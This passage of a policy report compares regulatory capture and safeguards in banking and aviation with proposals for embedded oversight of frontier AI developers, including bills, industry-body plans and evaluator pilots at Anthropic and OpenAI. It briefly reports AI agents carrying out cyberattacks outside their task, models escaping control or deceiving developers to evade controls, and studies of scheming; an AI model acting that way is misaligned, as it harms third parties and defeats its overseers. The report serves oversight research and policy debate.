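Researchers have also looked for capture in examiners' careers. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of bank regulators from their published CVs. They found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if examiners were lenient in the hope of a job. They suggest that banks pay for people who understand complicated rules, which would give an ambitious examiner a reason to be strict. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) found that financial companies became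 less risky after hiring former regulators, which also fits the idea that banks are buying expertise.

Evidence from the US patent office supports the darker view. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that patent examiners grant more patents to firms that later hire them, and are also more generous to other firms that might. This evidence is more direct because it compares individual decisions with individual job moves. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi could observe only total flows of people, so they could have missed a few lenient examiners. But patent examiners often decide each application alone, while several people contribute to a bank's rating. The revolving door probably matters most where one person can grant a valuable favour that nobody else will check.

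Leniency can also come from the agency itself. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared their ratings of the same banks and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. Because the schedule was fixed, banks in trouble couldn't arrange for an easier examiner, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons in the field.

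According to Lim and colleagues' summary, state regulators are more lenient than federal ones because they worry more about the local economy. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that hopes of a job in banking explained the difference. A state examiner who is lenient with a struggling bank may sincerely want to protect local borrowers, but the bank still benefits. More banks failed where state regulators were more lenient than federal ones.

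### The safeguards and what they cost

The best evidence for rotation comes from *Information and Incentives inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010), which studied a bank that regularly moved its loan officers to new borrowers. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news, because admitting a problem harms an officer's career less than having a successor discover it. Examiners with fixed terms should feel the same pressure, so rotation may improve their reports even before anyone moves.

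An agency loses more knowledge through rotation than through any other safeguard, and the office-closure studies suggest that a bank's accounts can't replace that knowledge. The agency can reduce the loss by staggering the moves, so that someone who knows the company always stays. It can also have the new examiner work alongside the old one for a few months, but then it has to pay two people for one job.

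Agencies lose little knowledge through cooling-off periods, since these apply to people who are leaving anyway. Under US law, senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving before they can take a job with the bank they examined. The FAA's two-year rule is narrower in one respect, because it doesn't stop former inspectors from taking a job with the airline they inspected. The studies of the revolving door don't test whether such rules work. If the results on patents carry over, a ban that covers one company will miss examiners who are lenient toward a whole industry. A broader ban would deter more of that leniency, but it would also put off applicants with industry experience, whom agencies already struggle to recruit.

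Horizontal examinations bring in colleagues who have no relationship with a bank's managers, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors who see many banks may pass on good practice, but they couldn't test this. Comparing banks can also hide bad habits that they all share. One of Beim's lessons was that supervisors had been judging banks against each other instead of against a fixed standard. Examiners on these reviews also have less time for the bank they know best.

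Agarwal and colleagues provide the strongest support for having a second regulator. The same banks reported worse loans and held more capital under federal examiners than under state examiners. The benefit depends on banks being unable to choose between the two. Lim and colleagues cite research showing that banks that switch regulators tend to get better ratings from the new one and fail more often. A second regulator also doesn't guarantee action. California's state regulator, which also supervised Silicon Valley Bank, later admitted it had been slow to make the bank fix its problems. Both agencies keep their knowledge under this arrangement, but the company has to answer many questions twice, and each agency may assume the other is dealing with a problem.

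Peer review is harder to judge, because the Fed's system-wide ratings committee can restrain a team that is unusually worried about its bank as well as one that is too fond of it. Reviewers know less about the bank than the people they are reviewing, and if everyone has to agree, the most cautious person can delay a strong finding. Beim's report and the 2026 review of Silicon Valley Bank both describe such delays. Review is more likely to help if one named official must decide by a set date, even when the reviewers disagree.

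An agency can also require examiners to put disagreements in writing. If Segarra's original finding, her superiors' objections and their reasons had all gone into a file that someone outside the team had to read, she might not have felt the need to record conversations. Written dissent doesn't reduce what examiners know about a firm, and it means less is lost when they rotate, because a new examiner can read what the last one was worried about and who overruled them.

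The Fed is now trying a version of this. *Once* reports that examination teams must send the leaders of supervision a monthly list of any matters where examiners weren't sure whether to act. Under the old habits, an examiner with doubts about Silicon Valley Bank could keep quiet at little personal risk. The lists should bring such doubts to senior officials sooner, but an examiner who has written one down may feel that someone else is now responsible for the problem.

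## Who has proposed resident oversight of AI developers, and in what form?

By December 2026, resident oversight of AI developers had supporters in universities, think tanks and both parties in Congress, though none of the bills proposing it had become law. Supporters agree that someone outside the company should watch it continuously, but disagree about who should employ that person. Some want civil servants, while others want private evaluators backed or licensed by the government, or an industry body like the one that polices stockbrokers. The choice of employer usually determines who pays the residents and who hears first about a problem.

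### Supervisors who work for the government

Wills would first have a legislature forbid companies to do certain things, such as train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Airlines, similarly, can't fly passengers without a certificate. An AI company that turned its supervisors away would lose the right to train its next model, which should worry it more than a fine.

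Supervisors would start with regular reports on what the company is doing, how it guards its models and what its tests found, and could then ask for more about anything that worried them. At first they would mostly help spread good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence. Wills's longer paper would also let them undo a release in such cases.

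This gradual start suits a government that doesn't yet know what to forbid. But supervisors who had spent years sharing advice might find it hard to refuse something for the first time, much as FAA inspectors find it hard to be strict about a procedure they helped an airline write. Wills also suggests that supervisors could stagger releases so that safety-critical institutions have time to adapt. That is a much bigger job than checking whether a company is careful, because supervisors would have to judge how quickly a hospital or a power company could prepare for a new capability, and they would learn little about that from the developer's documents.

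Two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School made the most direct comparison with banking. They argued that bank supervision offers the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs, as quoted in *Experts Everywhere*, a post attacking their article on the blog A Plebe's Site. Under their proposal, industry fees could fund the supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but the expert staff would have some protection from daily politics. The professors consider secrecy an advantage because banks tell supervisors things they could never safely publish.

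The blogger replies that examiners didn't prevent the failures of Silvergate, Signature and First Republic banks, and that the federal government can't keep secrets. Bank failures alone don't show that examiners are useless. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors found serious weaknesses but failed to make the bank fix them, which is a reason to give examiners clearer authority. The objection about secrets is harder to answer, because intruders have already read OCC officials' emails about banks, and a foreign government would presumably want a frontier model more than a bank's rating.

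Supporters of this approach have begun to work out what AI supervisors would examine. Supervisors would want whatever the company's own safety team relies on, such as logs of model outputs and the written reasoning that many models generate before they answer. They might also test a model without its usual safeguards to see what it could do if someone removed them. They would seldom need the training data, except perhaps to check for tampering, and could probably do without the training algorithms, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Like the Fed's supervisors, they would first ask whether the company manages its risks well. If an answer didn't convince them, they would examine the models directly, for instance by rerunning a safety test that had given a surprising result.

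### Do only banks and reactors have this kind of oversight?

Some people who build on Wills's work claim that only finance and nuclear power have full supervision of this kind, in which a dedicated team watches one company continuously. They reason that such teams are expensive, so a government will pay for them only where accidents are very damaging and the companies are few, and that AI would be the third industry to meet these conditions.

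The FAA's airline teams are a clear counterexample to the claim, because their inspectors are assigned to particular airlines, gather information all year and have wide discretion over how to act on it. Wills's own list of supervised industries includes aviation safety, food and drugs, and environmental protection. The claim could be limited to well-staffed teams, but bank teams are also small relative to the banks they oversee.

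The mistake makes the arrangement look more fragile than it is. If only a handful of companies could have dedicated teams, the government would have to abandon them once AI development spread to twenty or thirty firms. The FAA handles a larger number by having small airlines share an office, though it failed to staff the team it assigned to United properly.

The same writers, comparing AI with finance, think AI supervisors would rarely need to be based permanently at the company. The only exception they make is for work on a model's internals, which supervisors would do on site so that no copy of the model has to leave the premises.

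The evidence from other industries mostly supports them. The FAA and the New York Fed manage without desks at the companies they oversee, and the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had desks at the plant but didn't find the hole in the reactor lid. But remote oversight depends on the company's cooperation, and United gave its FAA inspectors no remote access to its safety records. A law that didn't provide for desks on site would need to guarantee remote access.

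The studies of closed field offices and Bobby Boutris's night in the hangar at Midway suggest that visits would still be useful. The closest equivalent to that hangar at an AI company may be its internal messaging system, where engineers discuss a strange test result before anyone writes a report about it. A supervisor with an account could read those messages from anywhere, though the engineers might move their conversation elsewhere.

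### Standing teams on the Federal Reserve's model

The most detailed plan for government examiners is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The plan would cover any company that has begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons and what it will do if a model crosses a stated threshold. The government would set minimum standards for these frameworks.

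ARI wants government evaluators to test the models and a separate standing team of government staff to examine the company's safety practices. It bases the standing team on the Fed's supervision of the largest banks.

Suppose a developer's framework promises tighter security once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without help, and evaluators find that the latest model can. To learn whether the company tightened security, the government would need examiners who read the company's records and question its staff. They might also find that the company skipped a promised test, which nobody could tell from the finished model.

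The examiners would work from quarterly reports on how far each company had automated its own AI research, including the share of computing power used by AI systems working autonomously and the share of those systems' output that a human had checked. Companies would also have to report any major change within four business days. Bank examiners receive similar reports, but nobody has decades of experience reading the kind that AI companies would file.

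Private firms might eventually take over some of the examinations. In ARI's first phase, the government would do them all. In the second, an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government accredits, would also examine each company in each area of risk. In the third, two IVOs would do so, one chosen by the company and the other assigned by the government. The government would still do a share of all examinations, and it alone would decide whether a company's framework is good enough. ARI isn't sure that a healthy market of IVOs will ever appear, so it designed the plan to work without one.

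In an emergency, a senior official could halt development, internal use or a public release at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or imminent. A provision on disputes could matter more from day to day. If someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI says the company should stop until the dispute is resolved. If an examiner's objection counted as a dispute, examiners would have something close to a veto, and companies would have strong reasons to contest the definition of "dispute".

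The government's teams would rotate, and ARI would restrict moves between examiner jobs and jobs at the companies being examined. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

ARI also joined a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen and asked the Senate in September 2026 for mandatory, independent audits under binding government standards. The coalition's letter doesn't require the auditors to be government employees (ARI, 2026).

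The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. But it also warns about a framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and developers may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. Such a rule favours the companies whose evaluators are most understaffed.

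### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Celeste Maloy (Republican) and Don Beyer (Democrat) have proposed the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs mentions civil penalties for violations and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

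According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the evaluators embedded in each company would test its models before the company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

An evaluator who had to test each model before internal use would be busy almost constantly, because AI companies update models often and try new ones on their own staff long before the public sees them. The evaluator would also learn a good deal about how the company makes decisions. Testing each model still seems more like certifying an aircraft than overseeing an airline, and whether it amounts to supervision depends on whether evaluators may also ask about things other than the model being tested, such as why managers overruled a safety team.

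The draft goes further than the other bills in regulating the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit what goes into building their models, or "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Regulators could enforce such a limit only by watching the research as it happened, not by testing a finished model, so this part of the bill needs residents most.

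The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given the pace of AI. Some delay is hard to avoid because an agency has to hire and train evaluators. In the meantime, the Secretary could order a company to halt but would have nobody inside the company to advise on whether an order was necessary.

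### Private evaluators with the government behind them

In September 2026 Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued for placing government-backed private evaluators inside AI developers. A few people from an outside organisation would join the company's internal chat, eat in its cafeteria, look through its logs and ask to talk to executives. They would investigate incidents and otherwise monitor the company's safety practices. Leicht wants them to oversee the whole company, including decisions such as how to set up a training run.

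He gives four reasons for not using officials. The most practical is that the government lacks people who can do the work, while specialist evaluation groups already have them and can hire quickly. He also expects the White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department to keep fighting over AI policy. If one of them trained a team of inspectors and then lost, the inspectors' skills might go unused, but a private group could work for whichever won.

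Leicht also prefers private evaluators to government officials because he thinks company staff would trust them more. He thinks staff would stop talking in a company chat channel if National Security Agency officials joined it, whereas evaluators know the staff and understand their jokes. He also considers it too intrusive for a government to put its own people inside private companies, which he compares to the Chinese Communist Party's practice. He calls his preference for private evaluators libertarian.

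Leicht is probably right about the shortage of skilled officials today, but a government that always hires outsiders will never fix it. Partly for this reason, ARI reserves some examinations for the government. Private evaluators are scarce too. Leicht names METR, a nonprofit, as the closest to a complete embedded evaluator and says Apollo Research is moving towards that, and he admits that the government shouldn't depend on one organisation.

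The best argument against Leicht follows from his own argument about trust, because an evaluator whom the staff like and confide in may come to see things their way. Leicht accepts this, but expects evaluators to grow tougher once the government makes evaluation compulsory and they no longer need an invitation. But airlines have never been free to refuse their inspectors, and Southwest's principal inspector still let it fly aircraft that were overdue for crack checks.

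Leicht's evaluators would have very little power of their own. They would answer the government's questions and could call an official who could intervene if a company seemed close to causing a catastrophe. That official would have to persuade the company. Leicht thinks a phone call from the White House would usually be enough, because OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't want to endanger their planned share offerings by suing. He would prefer a law, but doubts that Congress will pass one in time.

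This makes evaluators less separate from the government than he suggests. Employees who know that anything they tell an evaluator may reach the White House that afternoon have much the same reason to stay quiet as they would with an official in the channel. Still, his plan could start without new legislation. The White House has already moved some way towards it by giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

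### Licensed verifiers

Senator Adam Schiff seemed to want something similar. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and said that only legislation could make every company accept them. He has since introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. But independent verification organisations would do the checking, as they would under the FRONTIER Act in the House.

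Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that an under secretary would license and oversee independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each of the largest developers would have to retain an IVO to audit its risk management and report to federal overseers. Developers would also have to report serious incidents, and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

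A resident would be well placed to notice some of these incidents. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a company would have to report a model that escaped its developer's control, or one that deceived its developer to get round controls, even if nobody was harmed. Employees might see signs of either months before an outside auditor's next visit.

Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte's formal support. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, though it would let the government block dangerous models. An IVO would therefore have more influence over what counts as safe than a bank examiner has over what counts as enough capital.

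The idea behind both bills predates them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggested a voluntary version, in which several private bodies would compete to oversee developers, and developers who opted in would be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with their models. A voluntary scheme is easier for companies to accept, but the most reckless developer can stay out of it. The FRONTIER Act removes that option for the largest developers.

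Supporters of IVOs argue that the government would write bad rules because the subject changes too fast. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing detailed technical standards into law. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed about an earlier draft, argues against paying CAISI to run the tests because the tests don't exist yet. Under that draft, IVOs would monitor risk continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If an IVO found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

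The lack of accepted tests for AI safety is a good reason to let several independent verification organisations (IVOs) try different methods, but also to worry about competition between them. Because nobody agrees on what a safe AI model is, an IVO that wants business can offer a gentler test and sincerely believe it is better. Shopping around for a cheap boiler inspection carries little danger if everyone agrees on what a safe boiler is.

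### A self-regulator like the stockbrokers'

In mid-2026, the most popular model for overseeing AI developers was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google proposed a version in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed his own in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop another, which would report to the SEC. Claims Journal reports that this body would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards, but that it was unclear what tests the body would run or who would fund it.

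Both industries wanted more predictable oversight. In June the government had used export controls against Anthropic, which temporarily disabled two of its models, and OpenAI had changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Companies may prefer a permanent inspector whose standards they know to officials who arrive unannounced the week before a release.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, describes the proposed body in more detail. All frontier developers would have to join it. Its examiners would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even for internal use. A company could appeal a decision to the body's board, then to a federal supervisor built around CAISI, and finally to a court. The supervisor would handle the worst violations, including any that required suspending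 a model already in use.

Thomas relies on the board to prevent industry capture. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, which would keep out the industry's strongest opponents as well as its allies. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry.

Thomas's examiners would be full-time staff, and he expects them to feel loyal to the industry body rather than to any one developer. He doesn't assign a team to each company, so the people on site every day would be the companies' own safety officers. They might need a licence from the industry body to sign off on tests, and they would sit on a committee with direct access to its board. They would know far more than any visitor, but their employer would still pay them and could fire them, so the licence would help only if they feared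 losing it more than losing their jobs.

Thomas prefers an industry body mainly because it could pay enough to hire AI engineers. A good one costs roughly $1 million a year, and he doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that. He may be right about the salary, but he overstates how unusual industry funding would be for a government regulator, since fees from banks already fund the OCC. Leicht reports that by September many observers expected the FINRA plan either to fail or to produce a weak body.

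### Who pays the referee?

The main objection to private verifiers is that their customers are the companies they judge. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, points out that developers would typically choose and pay their IVO under most of these schemes, including the July version of the FRONTIER Act. An IVO that fails a model risks losing the client to a more lenient rival. Connecticut has already passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court.

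The problem is worse in a market this small. An IVO whose only clients are five frontier developers must get at least a fifth of its income from one of them, and an IVO with only two clients must get at least half from one. ARI wants to cap the share of income that an IVO can earn from any single developer, but unless IVOs find plenty of other work, the cap would have to be so high that losing a client would still matter to them.

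AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that covered a careless developer would eventually have to pay for the damage, so it would have a financial reason to assess developers carefully. This should work reasonably well for ordinary harms, such as AI-assisted theft from bank accounts. It would work less well for the disasters that worry people most, because an insurer, like a developer, can't pay out more than it owns.

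Other proposals keep private evaluators but give developers less control over how they are paid or chosen. ARI would collect the evaluators' fees in a fund run by the regulator, and would eventually have the government assign one of each company's two IVOs. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and pay evaluators. Thomas would fund his industry body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would spread the cost across all their customers and dilute each developer's influence. The FRONTIER Act as introduced relies more on disclosure, and would have the GAO report annually on whether auditors remained independent.

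Taking away the developer's choice of verifier probably matters more than moving the fee through a government fund, which would achieve little if the developer could still pick the verifier who received it. Nuclear plants and British banks both pay for scrutiny, but they gain little influence over it because they can't freely choose who does it.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who employs the residents? | Who pays? | What do they see? | What can anyone stop? | Whom do they tell? |
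|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-style supervision (Wills and the Wharton professors) | A government agency | Industry fees, in the professors' version | Internal documents, meetings and staff at any level | The agency can delay or change a release, or revoke a licence, in Wills's version | The agency's leaders |
| ARI blueprint | The government, with private verifiers possibly added later | Dedicated government funding; developers' fees for verifiers go through a regulator-run fund | Models, safety practices and reports on automated research | Senior officials can halt work for 72 hours, or longer through a court | The federal regulator |
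| SAFE AI Act | The government | No industry fee in the sponsors' announcement | Models before internal use or release | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | The Commerce Department |
| Leicht's embedded evaluators | Private organisations | Left open; government contracts are one option | Internal chat, logs and executives | Nothing directly; the White House can press the company | Whichever officials ask, and a named contact in an emergency |
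| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Private licensed verifiers | The developer, in FRONTIER's July version | How the developer manages its risks | The government can block dangerous models; MONITOR requires approval before release | Federal overseers |
| FINRA-style body, in Thomas's version | An industry body under federal supervision | A levy on sellers of computing power | Practices from data selection to monitoring after release | The body can hold back models that fail its tests; the supervisor can suspend released ones | The body's board, then the supervisor |

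In most of these plans, the person inside the company can't stop anything. An FAA principal inspector can hold up an airline's new training programme by not approving it, but an evaluator under the SAFE AI Act would have to convince the Commerce Secretary, and Leicht's would have to convince somebody at the White House. This protects companies from one overconfident inspector, but a warning also has to pass through several people who know less than the one who gave it. That happened with Silicon Valley Bank, and in AI there may be less time to act.

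Warnings may also not follow the official route. In November 2026, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the government had recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre to report informally to a White House office. If that continued, evaluators under the SAFE AI Act could officially work for the Commerce Department while their findings went to the same White House staff whom Leicht's private evaluators would call.

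## What have outside evaluators inside AI companies been able to see and publish?

By December 2026, outside evaluators working inside AI companies had studied test scores for unreleased models, read a private risk report and interviewed the researchers who build the models. They could publish their main conclusions, even when those were less reassuring than the company's own account. But the companies controlled much of the evidence, so readers had to take much on trust.

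### The pledge and the Accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task.

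Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how the company trains its models and how the finished models behave. Later steps would limit the pace of progress, first through agreements among companies in democracies and then through agreements between governments. Amodei considers evaluators the key to verifying any such limit, presumably because no company would slow down based only on a rival's promise to do the same.

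Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison makes his plan look stronger than it is, because Anthropic invited its evaluators and could ask them to leave, which a bank can't do with its examiners. He also wanted governments to require the same access at other companies. His November follow-up made this requirement one of his principles for legislation, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and some of the bills before Congress would partly establish it.

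Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more sceptical and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Those facts are a good reason not to let Amodei set the pace for the whole industry, but a weak reason to keep outsiders out of Anthropic.

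AI companies made a second promise on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent external auditors or evaluators. In December the White House said that six of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) would hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This commitment requires much less than Amodei's pledge, because a company could probably meet it by hiring a firm that visits once a year and never sees an internal message.

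### What evaluators could publish before

Outside testers used to get a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against the people overseeing them, thinks this is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test misses risks from the company's own use of the model before release and can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every use.

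Testers also had little freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts at the time. Testers had to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. The outputs of unreleased models were confidential. The contract terms were also confidential, so a tester who objected to a restriction might need permission to describe it. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers regardless of what they found, though some declined.

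OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Several on critical-sounding subjects passed this review, including Apollo's work on scheming. But a company that must approve a report's accuracy can use the review to dispute findings as well as to protect secrets.

In early 2026 METR got broader access from four companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company shared its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning models write out before they answer), and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. METR designed the exercise to cover whole companies and to be repeated periodically, so it was closer to supervision than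 to certifying a product, but it depended on the companies' consent throughout.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced new terms for METR's access on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR received company equipment and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use Anthropic's tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team can, and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions, which it describes as narrow.

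Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company shows evaluators safety-relevant material that it doesn't want to publish. Some of the material would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators tell the public what they concluded and as much of the evidence as they can. Bank examiners also see confidential material, but they tell the public almost nothing about it or their conclusions.

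Anthropic also wants its evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. METR's team relies on Anthropic for computers and desks. That alone is no cause for concern, since nuclear plants also provide their inspectors' offices, but nuclear inspectors are backed by an agency that the plant can't turn away.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would particularly help with the problem of trust, because another group could rerun them to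 see whether the results matched.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Altman had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the terms OpenAI announced on 16 November are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Between them, the four organisations will assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring, each within an agreed scope. They publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

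Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the fullest account of its terms. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, studying how well the company's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating by models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will get a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought, selected tests and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to employee-like access.

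OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This seems reasonable for anyone who will handle a company's secrets, but a company could also use screening to keep out an awkward critic. Southwest's managers once asked to have the inspector Bobby Boutris replaced, a request the FAA could refuse. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation can overrule them.

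The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Apollo worries most about these models because a company might rely on one for months before anyone outside knew it existed. The board's committee will get the unredacted findings, so somebody with influence over the company will at least read them.

Other terms protect Transluce's independence. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Such a list would have been useful at United, where FAA inspectors had no remote access to the airline's safety records.

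Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's access is limited in scope, but it is allowed to explain those limits publicly, which it considers an essential part of the arrangement.

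NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the choice of partners and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. The programme may move closer to that pledge. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment, based on deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

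### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn inside an AI company. It examines how much faster Anthropic now improves its models and how much of the speed-up comes from AI, which nobody could find out by testing a finished model.

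Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent a little over eleven weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

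METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests, although it gave METR more than METR had expected. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

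METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the team, though not all, shared this view.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimates that the scores of successive models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

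The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choices in analysing the scores. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these fit the data about equally well. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

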